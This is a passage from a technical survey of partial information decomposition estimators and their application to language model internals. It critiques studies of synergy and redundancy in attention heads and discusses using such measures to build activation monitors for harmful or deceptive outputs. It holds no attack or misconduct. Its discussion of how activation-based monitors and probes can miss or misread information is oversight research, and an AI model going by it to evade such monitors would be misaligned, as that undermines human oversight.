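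I(X;Y) = ½ log₂ (det Σ_X / det Σ_X|Y),

where Σ_X is the covariance of X, Σ_X|Y is the covariance that remains once Y is known, and the determinant (det) measures the volume of the cloud of values.

In *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) gave a method for computing the BROJA atoms when the target and both sources can be vectors. The method keeps each source's covariance with the target fixed and varies the covariance between the sources to minimize the information the two sources together give about the target. That minimum is the sum of the redundancy and the two unique atoms, so subtracting it from the actual joint information leaves the synergy. The search covers only Gaussian distributions, so it may overestimate the unique information and underestimate the redundancy and synergy. Venkatesh and colleagues conjecture that this restriction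 causes no error when the data are Gaussian.

One of their examples shows why they didn't use the simpler MMI. The target has two independent parts. Source 1 carries a strong signal about part 1 and a weak one about part 2, and source 2 does the reverse. The strong signal is three times the size of the noise and gives 1.66 bits. The weak one is the same size as the noise and gives 0.5 bits, so each source carries 2.16 bits in total.

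| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.14 |
| MMI | 2.16 | 0 | 1.30 |

The two totals are equal, so MMI gives no unique information and more than nine times as much synergy as the other measure. The two measures agree for a one-dimensional Gaussian target, but they can differ greatly when the target is a vector, such as a later activation.

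Venkatesh and colleagues tested the method in high dimensions by starting with a small system and repeatedly combining two independent copies of it, which should double every atom each time. The results were accurate to within one part in a million, with up to 128 dimensions in each source and in the target. But they gave the method the true covariance matrix, so the test shows that the optimisation is accurate but doesn't measure sampling error.

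With a covariance matrix estimated from N samples, the entropy of a Gaussian vector with d numbers is off by about

½ Σ log₂(1 − k/N), for k from 1 to d.

(The published formula omits the ½, which the definition of Gaussian entropy requires.) When the number of samples N is large, sampling bias inflates the estimated mutual information between a vector of a numbers and a vector of b numbers by about ab/(2N ln 2) bits, which is similar to the formula for counting. If the target and both sources have ten numbers each, then with 1,000 samples the joint term is inflated by 0.14 bits and each single term by 0.07 bits.

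This gives the error in the three mutual information terms, but not how to divide it among the atoms. Venkatesh and colleagues chose to reduce the minimum from their search by the same percentage as the joint information. They tested this correction on 100 random samples for each of several systems with 10 and 20 numbers per variable, and the atoms usually came close to their true values even in small samples. However, in a system whose sources had only unique information, the correction removed too much of it and left some false redundancy and synergy. The correction, which they describe as heuristic, could also make atoms negative, so they added a rule to prevent this.

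With a million samples, the method also came close to the exact BROJA values on simulated non-Gaussian counts. However, a Gaussian formula fails when the label is the XOR of two independent bits, as in the earlier example of lying. The label's covariance with each bit is zero, so the formula gives zero total information and misses the full bit of synergy. Gaussian synergy comes from linear effects. For example, if one source is signal plus noise and the other is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal.

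### More than two Gaussian sources

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, released formulas in May 2026 for any number of Gaussian sources. The formulas use their own measure, which relies on imaginary copies of the sources. Each copy has the same relationship with the target as the original, but the copies are independent of each other once the target is known. For two sources, redundancy is the mutual information between the copies. Total synergy is the extra information the real sources give beyond what the copies give:

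½ log₂ [det Cov(Y | copies) / det Cov(Y | real sources)].

Other outputs are the unique information each source has relative to all the others, and a breakdown of synergy by the number of sources it requires. The formulas do not give a value for redundancy among three or more sources.

The choice of measure matters even in a simple system. When two sources each equal the target plus independent noise of the same size, BROJA gives 0.5 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.29 bits of synergy, whereas the new formulas give 0.21 bits of redundancy, 0.29 bits unique to each source and no synergy. If the sources instead share the same noise and are almost identical, the new formulas give the same redundancy and unique information, but synergy falls to about −0.29 bits. This happens because the copies used in the new formulas ignore how the real sources relate to each other, so that relationship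 affects only the synergy term.

The accuracy test used five sources, each a single number. Two contained the same noise with opposite signs, so adding them cancelled it. The noise in the other three cancelled only when all three were combined. From 1,000 samples, the average estimates were within 0.004 bits of the true values, with a standard deviation below 0.05. The formulas assigned 5.4 bits of synergy to pairs and 4.7 to groups of three, as intended. But they also assigned 0.5 bits to groups of four and −1.3 to groups of five, although the system was built without synergy in groups of those sizes. These values come from the measure itself and would remain with unlimited data.

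Lyu and colleagues also timed the method on up to 500 sources, without measuring accuracy in these tests. Computing total synergy and unique information took less than a second for 300 sources, but the full breakdown exceeded the time limit of about 17 minutes with 15 sources.

### Neural optimisation of BROJA

Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, dropped the Gaussian assumption but restricted their method to a target and two sources that are single continuous numbers. The method has four steps:

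1. Replace each value by its rank in the sample, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Fit a copula, which is a model of how two variables depend on each other apart from their individual distributions, to each source–target pair.
3. Keep those two copulas fixed, and train a small neural network to vary how the sources depend on each other for each value of the target.
4. Minimise an upper bound on the conditional information I(X₁;Y|X₂). The result is the estimate of X₁'s unique information.

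The other atoms follow by subtraction, using mutual information terms from further copulas. Pakman and colleagues report excellent agreement with exact values for three Gaussian variables. They also applied the method to simulated neurons with 3,000 samples, but no exact values exist for those systems.

Lyu and colleagues name two sources of error. The fitted copula may have the wrong form, and the minimisation may stop short. Stopping short makes the unique information too high, and so makes redundancy and synergy too low, because both are calculated by subtracting it. The method would suit two probe scores and a continuous target, but not a yes-or-no label. Lyu and colleagues cite a two-source method by Barà and colleagues (2025) for a discrete target with continuous sources.

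### Nearest neighbours

The shared exclusions measure has an estimator that needs neither bins nor a model of the distribution. Ehrlich and colleagues adapted it from a standard method for mutual information, which uses the fact that samples lie close together where the probability is high. For each sample, the estimator finds the smallest distance within which k other samples match it on the target and on at least one source. It then counts the samples within that distance on at least one source (n_S) and those within it on the target (n_T). The redundancy, in units of 1/ln 2 or about 1.44 bits, is

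ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_S) + ψ(n_T)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend a k of 2, 3 or 4. A larger k reduces random variation but blurs fine detail.

In tests on four simple systems, the estimates converged to the true atoms as the sample grew, though more slowly when the target was two-dimensional or the information was high. The true atoms were computed beforehand from 200 million simulated points. An application to a simulated energy system used 100,000 points for two or three one-dimensional sources. The estimator handles only continuous variables, and extending it to mixtures of continuous and discrete variables is left to future work.

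Even an estimate that has converged perfectly to the measure's true value can show large synergy when one source is irrelevant. In one of the four systems, the target is source 1 plus a tiny amount of noise, and source 2 is unrelated to both. All 6.64 bits of the total information come from source 1, but the measure itself assigns 5.53 bits to redundancy, −5.53 to source 2's unique information and 5.53 to synergy.

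### Decoders in place of probabilities

The Redundant Information Neural Estimator (RINE) replaces the probability table with trained decoders. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant Information Neural Estimation*, train one network to predict the label from source 1 and another to predict it from source 2, and penalise them for making different predictions. If they can predict well while agreeing, the sources must share information about the label. The training minimises

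½ [loss of decoder 1 + loss of decoder 2] + β × disagreement,

where each loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the decoder gives the true label. Redundancy is the label's entropy minus the average loss. The penalty weight β starts small and grows during training, because a heavy penalty at the outset can push both networks into always making the same constant prediction.

Kleinman and colleagues tested the estimator on four small systems with a β of 15. The values are in bits:

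| System | Expected redundancy | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each source gives a different bit | 0 | 0.006 |
| AND gate | 0 | 0.007 |
| One shared bit plus one XOR bit | 1 | 0.977 |
| Source 2 is a slightly noisy copy of source 1 | 0.99 | 0.984 |

The AND gate's expected value is zero because RINE approximates Griffith and colleagues' strict measure, which requires an exact function of each source.

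Under the strict measure, the noisy copy's redundancy is also zero, since even rare noise prevents two decoders from always agreeing unless their predictions are constant. RINE gives 0.984 because a β of 15 allows a little disagreement. That seems more sensible, but it depends on β, and a high enough penalty would reduce the estimate to zero. With no penalty, the formula would average the two sources' information, so a perfect source and a useless one would appear to share half a bit. Since real activations are noisy, RINE estimates need to be reported with their β.

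RINE can handle much larger sources than the other methods. Kleinman and colleagues applied it to the left and right halves of small colour photographs, with 1,536 pixel values in each half. Redundancy rose as they widened the two crops until they overlapped, as expected. They also applied it to recordings of 97 neurons from a monkey preparing to reach for one of eight targets, with 728 reaches for training and 728 for testing. Redundancy between neighbouring time windows was close to the maximum of 3 bits. The results of both tests are plausible, but their error can't be measured because the true values are unknown. In a simulated task where the true values were known, the estimate stayed nearly constant as they added inputs unrelated to the label.

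The estimate also depends on what the decoders can learn. Encrypting an activation leaves its mutual information unchanged but can reduce the usable information to zero for any realistic decoder. This dependence is arguably an advantage for a monitor, which can act only on information it can decode. But simple decoders can miss synergy. RINE gives only redundancy, so estimating synergy requires another decoder that takes both sources as input. If that decoder is a logistic probe, it will detect no information in an XOR, and the synergy will appear to be zero.

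*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) used RINE with two logistic probes on language model activations and described the result as a lower bound on the true redundancy. For the strict measure, this holds if the probes agree exactly and the loss is measured on held-out data. A finite penalty on disagreement, or overfitting, can raise the estimate above the true value.

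### What a lower bound can certify

The label's entropy minus a decoder's expected loss on new data is a lower bound on a single mutual information term, because no decoder can extract more information about the label than the activations contain. In practice the loss is estimated from a finite test set, so the bound has a margin of error.

The number of samples limits how much information such a method can certify. Suppose the source and target are identical and all N samples have different values. The variable could have infinitely many possible values and unlimited information, but it could also have only 100N² equally likely values, since N draws from that many would rarely include a repeat. In that case the information is 2 log₂N + 6.6 bits. A guarantee that holds for every distribution must allow for this possibility, so it can't certify more than about 27 bits from 1,000 samples or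 46 bits from a million. McAllester and Stratos proved a general version of this limit, in which the largest certifiable amount grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

This matters when the target is a later activation, which could have thousands of bits of entropy, but not when it is a yes-or-no label, which has at most 1 bit. Gaussian formulas can give larger values only because they assume the shape of the distribution.

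Lower bounds on all the terms don't give a bound on their difference. In the example of the two witnesses with independent mistakes, the reports carry 0.53 bits each and 0.74 together, so MMI's synergy is 0.21. If the joint decoder recovers all 0.74 bits but the single decoders recover only 0.43 each, the estimate of synergy is 0.31, which is too high. If the joint decoder recovers 0.60 bits and the single decoders recover all 0.53, the estimate is 0.07, which is too low. A lower bound on MMI synergy requires a lower bound on the joint term and upper bounds on the single terms. A decoder's poor performance doesn't provide an upper bound, since a better decoder might exist.

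*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) illustrates the problem. It divides an agent's 128-number internal state into halves and compares how much information the halves and the whole contain about whether obstacles are nearby. It trains a network to maximise a lower bound on each of the three mutual information terms, which gives a redundancy of 0.87 bits. The paper treats this as proof that the state stores the information redundantly. But the calculation overstates the redundancy if training missed more information in the whole state than in the two halves combined.

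### Activations with thousands of dimensions

A language model's layer often has several thousand numbers per token. This table compares that with what each estimator has handled:

| Estimator | Largest test with known true values | Accepts a yes-or-no label |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | No fixed limit, but cells multiply with every number | Yes |
| Gaussian BROJA | 20 numbers per source from samples, 128 with the true covariance | Only as an approximation |
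| Multi-source Gaussian | Five sources of one number | Only as an approximation |
| Neural BROJA | One number per source | No |
| Nearest neighbours | One number per source | No |
| Decoders (RINE) | Small gates and a simulated eight-class task | Yes |

Only decoders fit activations of this size directly, and nobody in these studies checked them against true values on anything as complex as a language model layer. The Gaussian formulas can in principle handle thousands of dimensions, but they need many more samples than dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions in each source and in the target, a joint term estimated from a million samples would still be about 24 bits too high. If there are fewer samples than dimensions, the covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and the formulas fail. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal. The result then depends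 on the units of the activations, and too large a constant greatly reduces the estimated synergy.

The alternative is to reduce the activations to a few numbers first. Venkatesh and colleagues kept the top ten principal components of each brain region in recordings from mice, because their sample was too small for many more. This is risky for rare behaviour. Suppose harmful conversations shift the activation along some direction by five standard deviations, enough for a probe to detect them easily. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the shift adds only 0.25% to the variance in that direction, so the top principal components would almost certainly not capture it.

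A probe can find such a direction because it uses the labels, but this also lets it overfit. With 4,096 numbers per conversation, a linear probe can usually separate 1,000 conversations perfectly under any labelling, including a random one. If the random labels are split evenly between two classes, the probe's score would then appear to carry a full bit of information about them. The researcher therefore has to train the probe on one set of conversations and estimate the atoms on another. Even then, separate probes on each source can lose synergy, as they do in the lying example.

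### Checks before trusting an estimate

Shuffling the labels shows how much information an estimator reports when there is none. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels across conversations and repeats the whole analysis, including any probe training or choice of components, for each of a few hundred shuffles. In the ten-bin example, the shuffled results would centre on about 0.065 bits of synergy with a spread of 0.01. A real result of 0.07 would be consistent with chance, while 0.12 would show that the sources carry some information about the label. If each conversation supplies many tokens, they should all keep the same label during the shuffle, because shuffling tokens independently would underestimate the results expected by chance.

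But shuffling removes all the information at once, so it can't show whether the information that remains is synergy. Testing that requires synthetic data with known atoms. A researcher can simulate a shared bit, a unique bit and an XOR, pad each source with noise to match the dimension of the real activations, and then apply a separate random rotation to each source. These rotations leave the BROJA atoms unchanged, so the true values remain known. The simulation should use the same sample size and base rate as the real study. An estimator that fails to recover the XOR bit in this simulation can't support a claim that the model has no synergy.

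Sample-size curves expose inflation in the real data. The researcher repeats the estimate on random subsets and sees whether it settles down:

| Samples | No true synergy | True synergy of 0.1 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.165 |
| 2,000 | 0.032 | 0.132 |
| 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.116 |

Once the sample is large enough, the inflation halves each time the sample doubles. Doubling the estimate from 2,000 samples and subtracting the estimate from 1,000 then gives roughly the true value, 0 or 0.1 bits. Decoder-based estimates on fresh data usually rise with sample size instead, because decoders trained on more examples extract more information.

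The same curves show why comparisons need equal sample sizes. A monitor that computed synergy from 4,000 conversations last month and 1,000 this month would show a fourfold rise even if nothing had changed. Venkatesh and colleagues had this problem in their mouse data, where one condition had far fewer trials than the other. They randomly discarded trials from the larger condition until the numbers matched, and still found higher redundancy in the originally smaller condition.

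The bootstrap, a common way to compute error bars, draws new samples from the original one with replacement, so each new sample omits about a third of the original data points and repeats others. This increases the inflation, and the repeated points also distort nearest-neighbour distances. Venkatesh and colleagues got more stable results by counting only the distinct points when they corrected for bias, but they describe their error analysis as preliminary. Researchers should also repeat the estimate with other settings, such as the number of bins, k, β or the decoder's size. If the sign of a difference between two conditions depends on one of these settings, more data alone won't show which sign is correct.

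## What studies of synergy and redundancy in language models found

Researchers applied PID to small networks before they tried it on language models. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan applied it to generative networks in 2017, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite that work as evidence that representations shift from redundancy to synergy during training. Ehrlich and colleagues then applied it to five-neuron image classifiers. In 2024, Proca and colleagues studied networks that learn several tasks. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, synergy rises as networks learn more varied tasks, and tasks that require combining inputs depend on synergistic neurons. Other researchers then used PID to study image generators and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data.

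The idea for the best-known study of language models came from neuroscience. In 2022 Luppi and colleagues reported that the human brain has a "synergistic core" of regions linked to complex thought, which interact mainly through synergy, while sensory and motor regions rely more on redundancy. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used much the same method to look for this arrangement in language models.

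### The synergistic core

The researchers wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, abstract or creative thinking, and emotional or social understanding. The prompts included a question about how many apples are left if someone has 15 and gives away 5, and a request for a poem about a journey through a desert. Models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families each wrote a 100-token response to every prompt, and the researchers recorded the norm of each attention head's output at every token. They also tested DeepSeek V2 Lite, for which they recorded the norms of experts instead of heads.

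They then analyzed the heads in pairs. The sources are the two heads' norms at one token, and the target is the same two heads' norms at the next token. Since the target is also a pair, they used an extension of PID called integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which sorts information by how the pair carries it at each of the two tokens. There are four possibilities at each token, which gives 16 combinations, called atoms. For example, one atom is the information that only head 1 carries at the first token and both heads carry at the next. The study uses two of the 16 atoms, persistent synergy (information that is synergistic at both tokens) and persistent redundancy (information that is redundant at both).

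For each head, the researchers averaged synergy and redundancy over all pairs that included it, all tokens and all prompts. They ranked the heads by synergy and again by redundancy, then subtracted one rank from the other. In every model family, heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. DeepSeek's expert modules showed the same pattern across layers.

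The arch comes from training. The developers of the model Pythia-1B released copies saved at many points in its training. In the earliest copies, the ranks showed no pattern across layers, and the arch formed gradually in later ones. This is good evidence, though from only one model, that the architecture alone doesn't produce the arch. It is weaker evidence that the arch marks "learned competence", as the researchers suggest, because almost everything about a network changes during training.

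A difference between ranks also can't show that synergy dominates anywhere. Here is an invented example with three heads:

| Head | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 | +2 |

Head C is the most synergistic head by this method, even though it has ten times as much redundancy as synergy. Some head would come top in any network. The study found that middle-layer heads rank higher among all the heads for synergy than they do for redundancy.

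### Which measure the study used

The paper almost certainly used MMI, although its methods section gives the formula for I_min. *Claims of emergence*, which also has Rosas as an author, describes the study as using MMI. The I_min formula sums over separate target values, but norms are continuous, and the paper doesn't mention binning them. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a later study with a nearly identical method, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the public ΦID software with a Gaussian estimator and MMI. They also wrote "I_min" in their redundancy formula, but the expression after the symbol is MMI, so this looks like a confusion of labels.

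I_min and MMI agree for a single Gaussian target, but the target in this study is a pair of norms, so the choice of measure could matter. Suppose two heads are unrelated, and each head's norm gives 0.5 bits of information about its own next value. MMI takes the smaller of the two amounts, so it gives 0.5 bits of redundancy about the pair of next values. I_min gives only 0.27 bits because it takes the smaller amount for each outcome before averaging, and the head that gives less information varies between outcomes.

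A more serious problem is that MMI violates independent identity, the requirement that two independent sources share nothing about a copy of themselves. A pair of heads whose norms persist from one token to the next is close to such a copy. In ΦID with MMI, the cumulative redundancy from a list of groups α now to a list β at the next token is

I_∩(α→β) = min I(A now; B next), over every group A in α and B in β.

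Suppose two heads have nothing to do with each other, and each holds a fair bit that never changes. The cumulative values, in bits, are:

| Now ↓ / Next → | Either head | Head 1 | Head 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Persistent synergy is calculated by taking the last number in each row, subtracting the two middle ones and adding the first, which gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 for the four rows. Combining those results in the same way gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits. Persistent redundancy is the top-left entry, which is zero. So these two heads get 2 bits of persistent synergy although they never interact. Four of the other atoms are −1 bit, which keeps the total at 2. Under a measure that satisfied independent identity, the 1s in the top-right and bottom-left corners would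 be 0, and so would the persistent synergy.

The same thing happens with Gaussian norms. For two unrelated heads, each norm gives some information about its own next value, and persistent synergy is twice the smaller of these two amounts. A head could therefore rank as highly synergistic just because its norm is predictable from token to token and unrelated to the norms of other heads.

This doesn't prove that the core is an artefact, since heads in a real model do affect one another. A researcher could test this with fairly little effort by pairing one head's norms from one response with another head's norms from a different response, so the two can't interact, and recomputing the ranks. If the arch still appeared, it would mostly reflect how predictable single heads are.

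### Switching heads off

The researchers next tested whether the high-ranking heads matter to the model. They switched heads off one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with that of switching them off in five random orders. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. The intact and altered models both read text that the intact model had written, so that an early difference in output couldn't cause larger ones later. In all four models, removing heads in order of synergy changed the probabilities more than removing them in random order.

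In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of selected heads and tested the models on competition math problems from the MATH benchmark. Noise in the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy the most, noise in random heads reduced it less, and noise in the redundant heads had the smallest effect.

These interventions show that the ranking identifies heads the models depend on, but not that synergy is the reason. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while a random selection is spread over the whole network, and the paper doesn't describe matching the two groups by depth. Removing middle-layer heads might do more damage regardless of their synergy. So might removing many heads from the same few layers. In a model with 32 layers, a quarter of the heads could be every head in eight neighbouring layers, whereas a random quarter leaves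 most heads in each layer working.

A fair comparison would remove the same number of heads from each layer, choosing the most synergistic heads in one condition and random heads in the other. If the gap disappeared, a builder could use a head's layer number instead of the decomposition.

However, several other groups have found that models can lose middle layers without much harm. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those groups tested tasks that needed little integration of information. Their 60 prompts include grammar corrections and simple sums, so they could test this explanation by comparing the damage across the six prompt categories.

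### Training only the core

In one experiment, the researchers further trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, but updated only half of its heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning on MATH problems, updating the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half (measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs). With supervised training on worked solutions, the three choices didn't differ significantly.

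Each condition had five runs. At that sample size, a g of 1.4 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 on an ordinary t-test, so the advantage over random heads is barely significant. The evidence for an advantage over redundant heads is much stronger.

The smaller effect is even less certain because of how the researchers chose the scores. They evaluated each 5,000-step run on MATH every 500 steps from step 2,500 and reported the best of the six scores. (The figure caption refers to the last five evaluations but lists six.) Choosing the best score on the same benchmark used for the final result raises every condition's average, especially where scores fluctuate most. If six scores vary randomly around a fixed level, the best of them will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above it. A condition whose scores have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point would then gain about 0.6 points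 more than one with a standard deviation of half a point, even with no real difference between them.

Selecting the best checkpoint can also inflate g without changing the difference in accuracy. The best of six random scores varies 64% as much between runs as a single score does, and dividing by that smaller spread raises g by more than 50%. Successive checkpoints of a real run resemble each other, so both effects are probably weaker than this. Reporting the final checkpoint, or using separate problems to choose the checkpoint, would remove them.

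The contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised training is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to memorisation, which supervised training tends to produce and which could happen in any head. But the two experiments differed in training data as well as method. Depth is again a possible explanation, since training the synergistic half mostly means training the middle of the network.

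### What pairs of heads leave out

*Claims of emergence* notes that the core study measures how common synergy is between pairs of heads and doesn't cover larger groups. For example, suppose three heads each hold an independent fair bit, and a label is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. No pair of heads carries any information about the label, but all three together determine it.

The choice of target hides even some synergy between two heads. In the earlier example of lying, suppose one head carries the truth bit, another carries the assertion bit, and a third head's next value is the XOR of the two. A monitor builder would like to find this synergy, but none of the study's pairwise decompositions reveals it. The decomposition of the first two heads covers only their own next values, not the third head's, and pairing either of them with the third leaves out the other bit needed to compute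 the XOR.

Averaging a head's interactions across its partners also loses information. If a head interacts strongly with one partner and not at all with 500 others, its average is close to zero. The analysis of heads also omits each layer's neurons, which hold many of a model's parameters. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list this omission and their use of norms among their limitations.

### Reasoning across layers

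Zhang and colleagues repeated much of the core study on models solving GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They recorded the norms of heads on ten questions, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, and computed the same two atoms, calling persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation". They subtracted the scores themselves, in bits, which avoids the problem with ranks. But two unrelated heads with predictable norms would still get a positive score because of the problem with MMI.

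Zhang and colleagues found that composition was highest in the middle layers of their main model, Qwen3-8B. The high scores began earlier in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, heads of both kinds alternated across the middle layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and the pattern was broad and noisy in Gemma3-12B. They count all of these as the same pattern because the high scores lie away from the outermost layers, a loose criterion that few results would have failed. When they scored whole layers by the output of their neurons alone, composition instead rose gradually and was strongest towards the later part of the middle layers.

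Their best evidence about the middle layers comes from a probing experiment that didn't use PID. They gave the model word sequences that followed simple rules, such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat" or "oil pig pig oil"), using two vocabularies with no words in common. They trained a probe on one vocabulary to identify the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other. The probe worked best in the middle layers, where the words themselves were harder to identify. The middle layers therefore seem to hold abstract patterns, but because the experiment tested layers rather than heads, it doesn't show that the heads with the most synergy produce those patterns.

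Zhang and colleagues also removed heads in different orders. Accuracy fell fastest when they started with composition heads, more slowly with random heads and slowest with preservation heads. They left the first and last layers out of this test, which removes the most obvious effect of depth, but depth could still explain some of the difference among the remaining layers.

### Redundant triples in GPT-2 and BERT

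In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) treated attention heads as players in a game and measured what groups of three contribute beyond their smaller subgroups. Every triple had net redundancy, and for two older and smaller models, GPT-2 and BERT, all the triples came from the first layer. This seems to fit the core study's finding that early layers are redundant, but the two studies measured different things.

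Bouchaffra used no target and no time lag. For each of 500 GSM8K examples, the study recorded which token positions each head attended to most, and turned that sequence of positions into one symbol. The score for three heads is

H(1,2) + H(1,3) + H(2,3) − H(1) − H(2) − H(3) − H(1,2,3).

This is the co-information with its sign reversed, with any two of the heads as the sources and the remaining one as the target. It describes only how the heads relate to one another, whereas the core study examined what information two heads carry about their own future.

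The numbers are probably an artefact of the sample size. A sequence of positions is so detailed that nearly every example will have its own symbol. If all 500 symbols are different, the measured entropy of a head is ln 500, or 6.215 nats, the study's unit (8.97 bits). The joint entropy of two or three heads is also 6.215, since it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples. The mutual information between two heads is then 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215, whether or not the heads are related. Almost all of BERT's pairs have exactly this value.

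GPT-2's results fit the same explanation. Head 1 has lower entropy than the other heads. If the symbols of heads 0 and 2 never repeat, the formula for heads 0, 1 and 2 reduces to minus the entropy of head 1. Bouchaffra reports −5.403 for this triple, and the lowest values for pairs are about 5.4. Shuffling the examples separately for each head would destroy any true relationship between the heads but leave these numbers unchanged. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against redundancy in early layers. It also has no triples from the middle layers of GPT-2 or BERT for comparison.

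Bouchaffra also used the entropies to decide which heads to remove. Removing 20% of GPT-2's heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better. The selection rule uses single heads and pairs but no triples, so its success doesn't support the finding about triples.

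### Images and text as sources

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied the decomposition to a model's inputs instead of its components. They studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. The sources were the averaged representations of the image and of the text, and the target was the model's answer. They estimated the BROJA atoms with a neural network. To find out what the model would answer from the text alone, they replaced the image's representation with random noise of a similar scale. They replaced the text's representation in the same way to find out what it would answer from the image alone.

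Models relied heavily on synergy between image and text for general visual reasoning (MMBench) and questions about whether an object is present (POPE). For questions about relations between objects (Reefknot) and medical images (PMC-VQA), they relied less on synergy and more on unique information from the text. Among model families, Qwen-VL and InternVL tended towards synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on text.

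On MMBench and POPE, models with more synergy were also more accurate. Co-information predicted accuracy about as well. These are the rank correlations with accuracy across the 26 models:

| Benchmark | Synergy | Co-information |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.70 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | −0.35 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | −0.59 |

Co-information is redundancy minus synergy, which explains the minus signs. It is the better predictor of accuracy on PMC-VQA, and it can be calculated without choosing a partial information decomposition measure. The researchers therefore wouldn't have needed to choose one if they had only wanted to predict accuracy.

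Part of the correlation may come from how well models follow instructions. The researchers marked an answer correct only if its first token was the right letter, so a model that replied in a full sentence got no credit. If a model gave too little probability to the listed options, they also replaced its prediction with equal probabilities, which removes the information in it. A model that ignored the answer format could therefore score lower on both accuracy and synergy.

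To check the meaning of synergy, Xiu and colleagues removed the images and found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This result is reassuring, but the check is not very independent because the synergy estimate already compares answers given with and without a usable image. Using noise is also a problem, because the true text-only distribution is an average over the images that could accompany a text, and a model may respond quite differently to noise. The three sets of answers are then not guaranteed to fit a single joint distribution, which the PID equations require.

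The researchers also followed the atoms through the layers by applying the model's final output step to each intermediate layer. Synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers, often dipped, and then jumped at the last layer, where the core study found mostly redundancy. This study measured how an image and a text together determine an answer, while the core study measured how pairs of heads predict their own norms, so the two results are compatible. Part of the jump may come from the method, because the final output step is designed to read only the last layer.

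In a reproduction of LLaVA-1.5's training, synergy stayed low while the model learned to align images with text, then rose once it began training on visual instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version gained more synergy, while the 13-billion-parameter version gained more unique information from text.

### From structure to harmful behaviour

None of these experiments tried to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The prompts in the core study are all innocuous, and its ranks are averages over all 60 prompts, so they describe the model rather than any one response. Xiu and colleagues came closest to testing misbehaviour, since POPE and Reefknot measure hallucination, but they compared average synergy between models. For monitoring, the amount of synergy on a particular question would have to indicate whether the answer is wrong, and one of their examples suggests that it may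 not. A Gemma 3 model correctly identified Massachusetts on a map with no synergy, because the image overrode the text, which had pointed to Vermont.

The synergistic core could still help a builder decide where to put a probe. To test this, the builder would train one probe on the most synergistic heads and another on the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, using the same harm labels. The builder would then compare how many harmful conversations each probe catches at the same false-alarm rate. The outcome is hard to guess, because how much a model's accuracy on mathematics problems drops when it loses a head doesn't show how much information that head carries about harm.

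For future work, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues propose the more direct approach of computing synergy separately for each token. A monitor could calculate this score without harm labels and with a delay of one token. It is an open question whether the score changes when a model lies or helps with something dangerous. Researchers would also have to show that it doesn't change just as much when the model switches from prose to arithmetic.

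## Audits and detectors built on the decomposition

Three studies from 2026 use the decomposition, or something close to it, to judge a model or its output. One checks whether a model has really forgotten data, another looks for the attention heads behind false statements about images, and the third looks for repetitive steps in written reasoning.

### Checking whether a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training texts without the expense of retraining the model from scratch. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, so companies have a legal reason to use it. An unlearned model may stop repeating a text but still hold traces of it internally, which Goel and colleagues call shallow unlearning.

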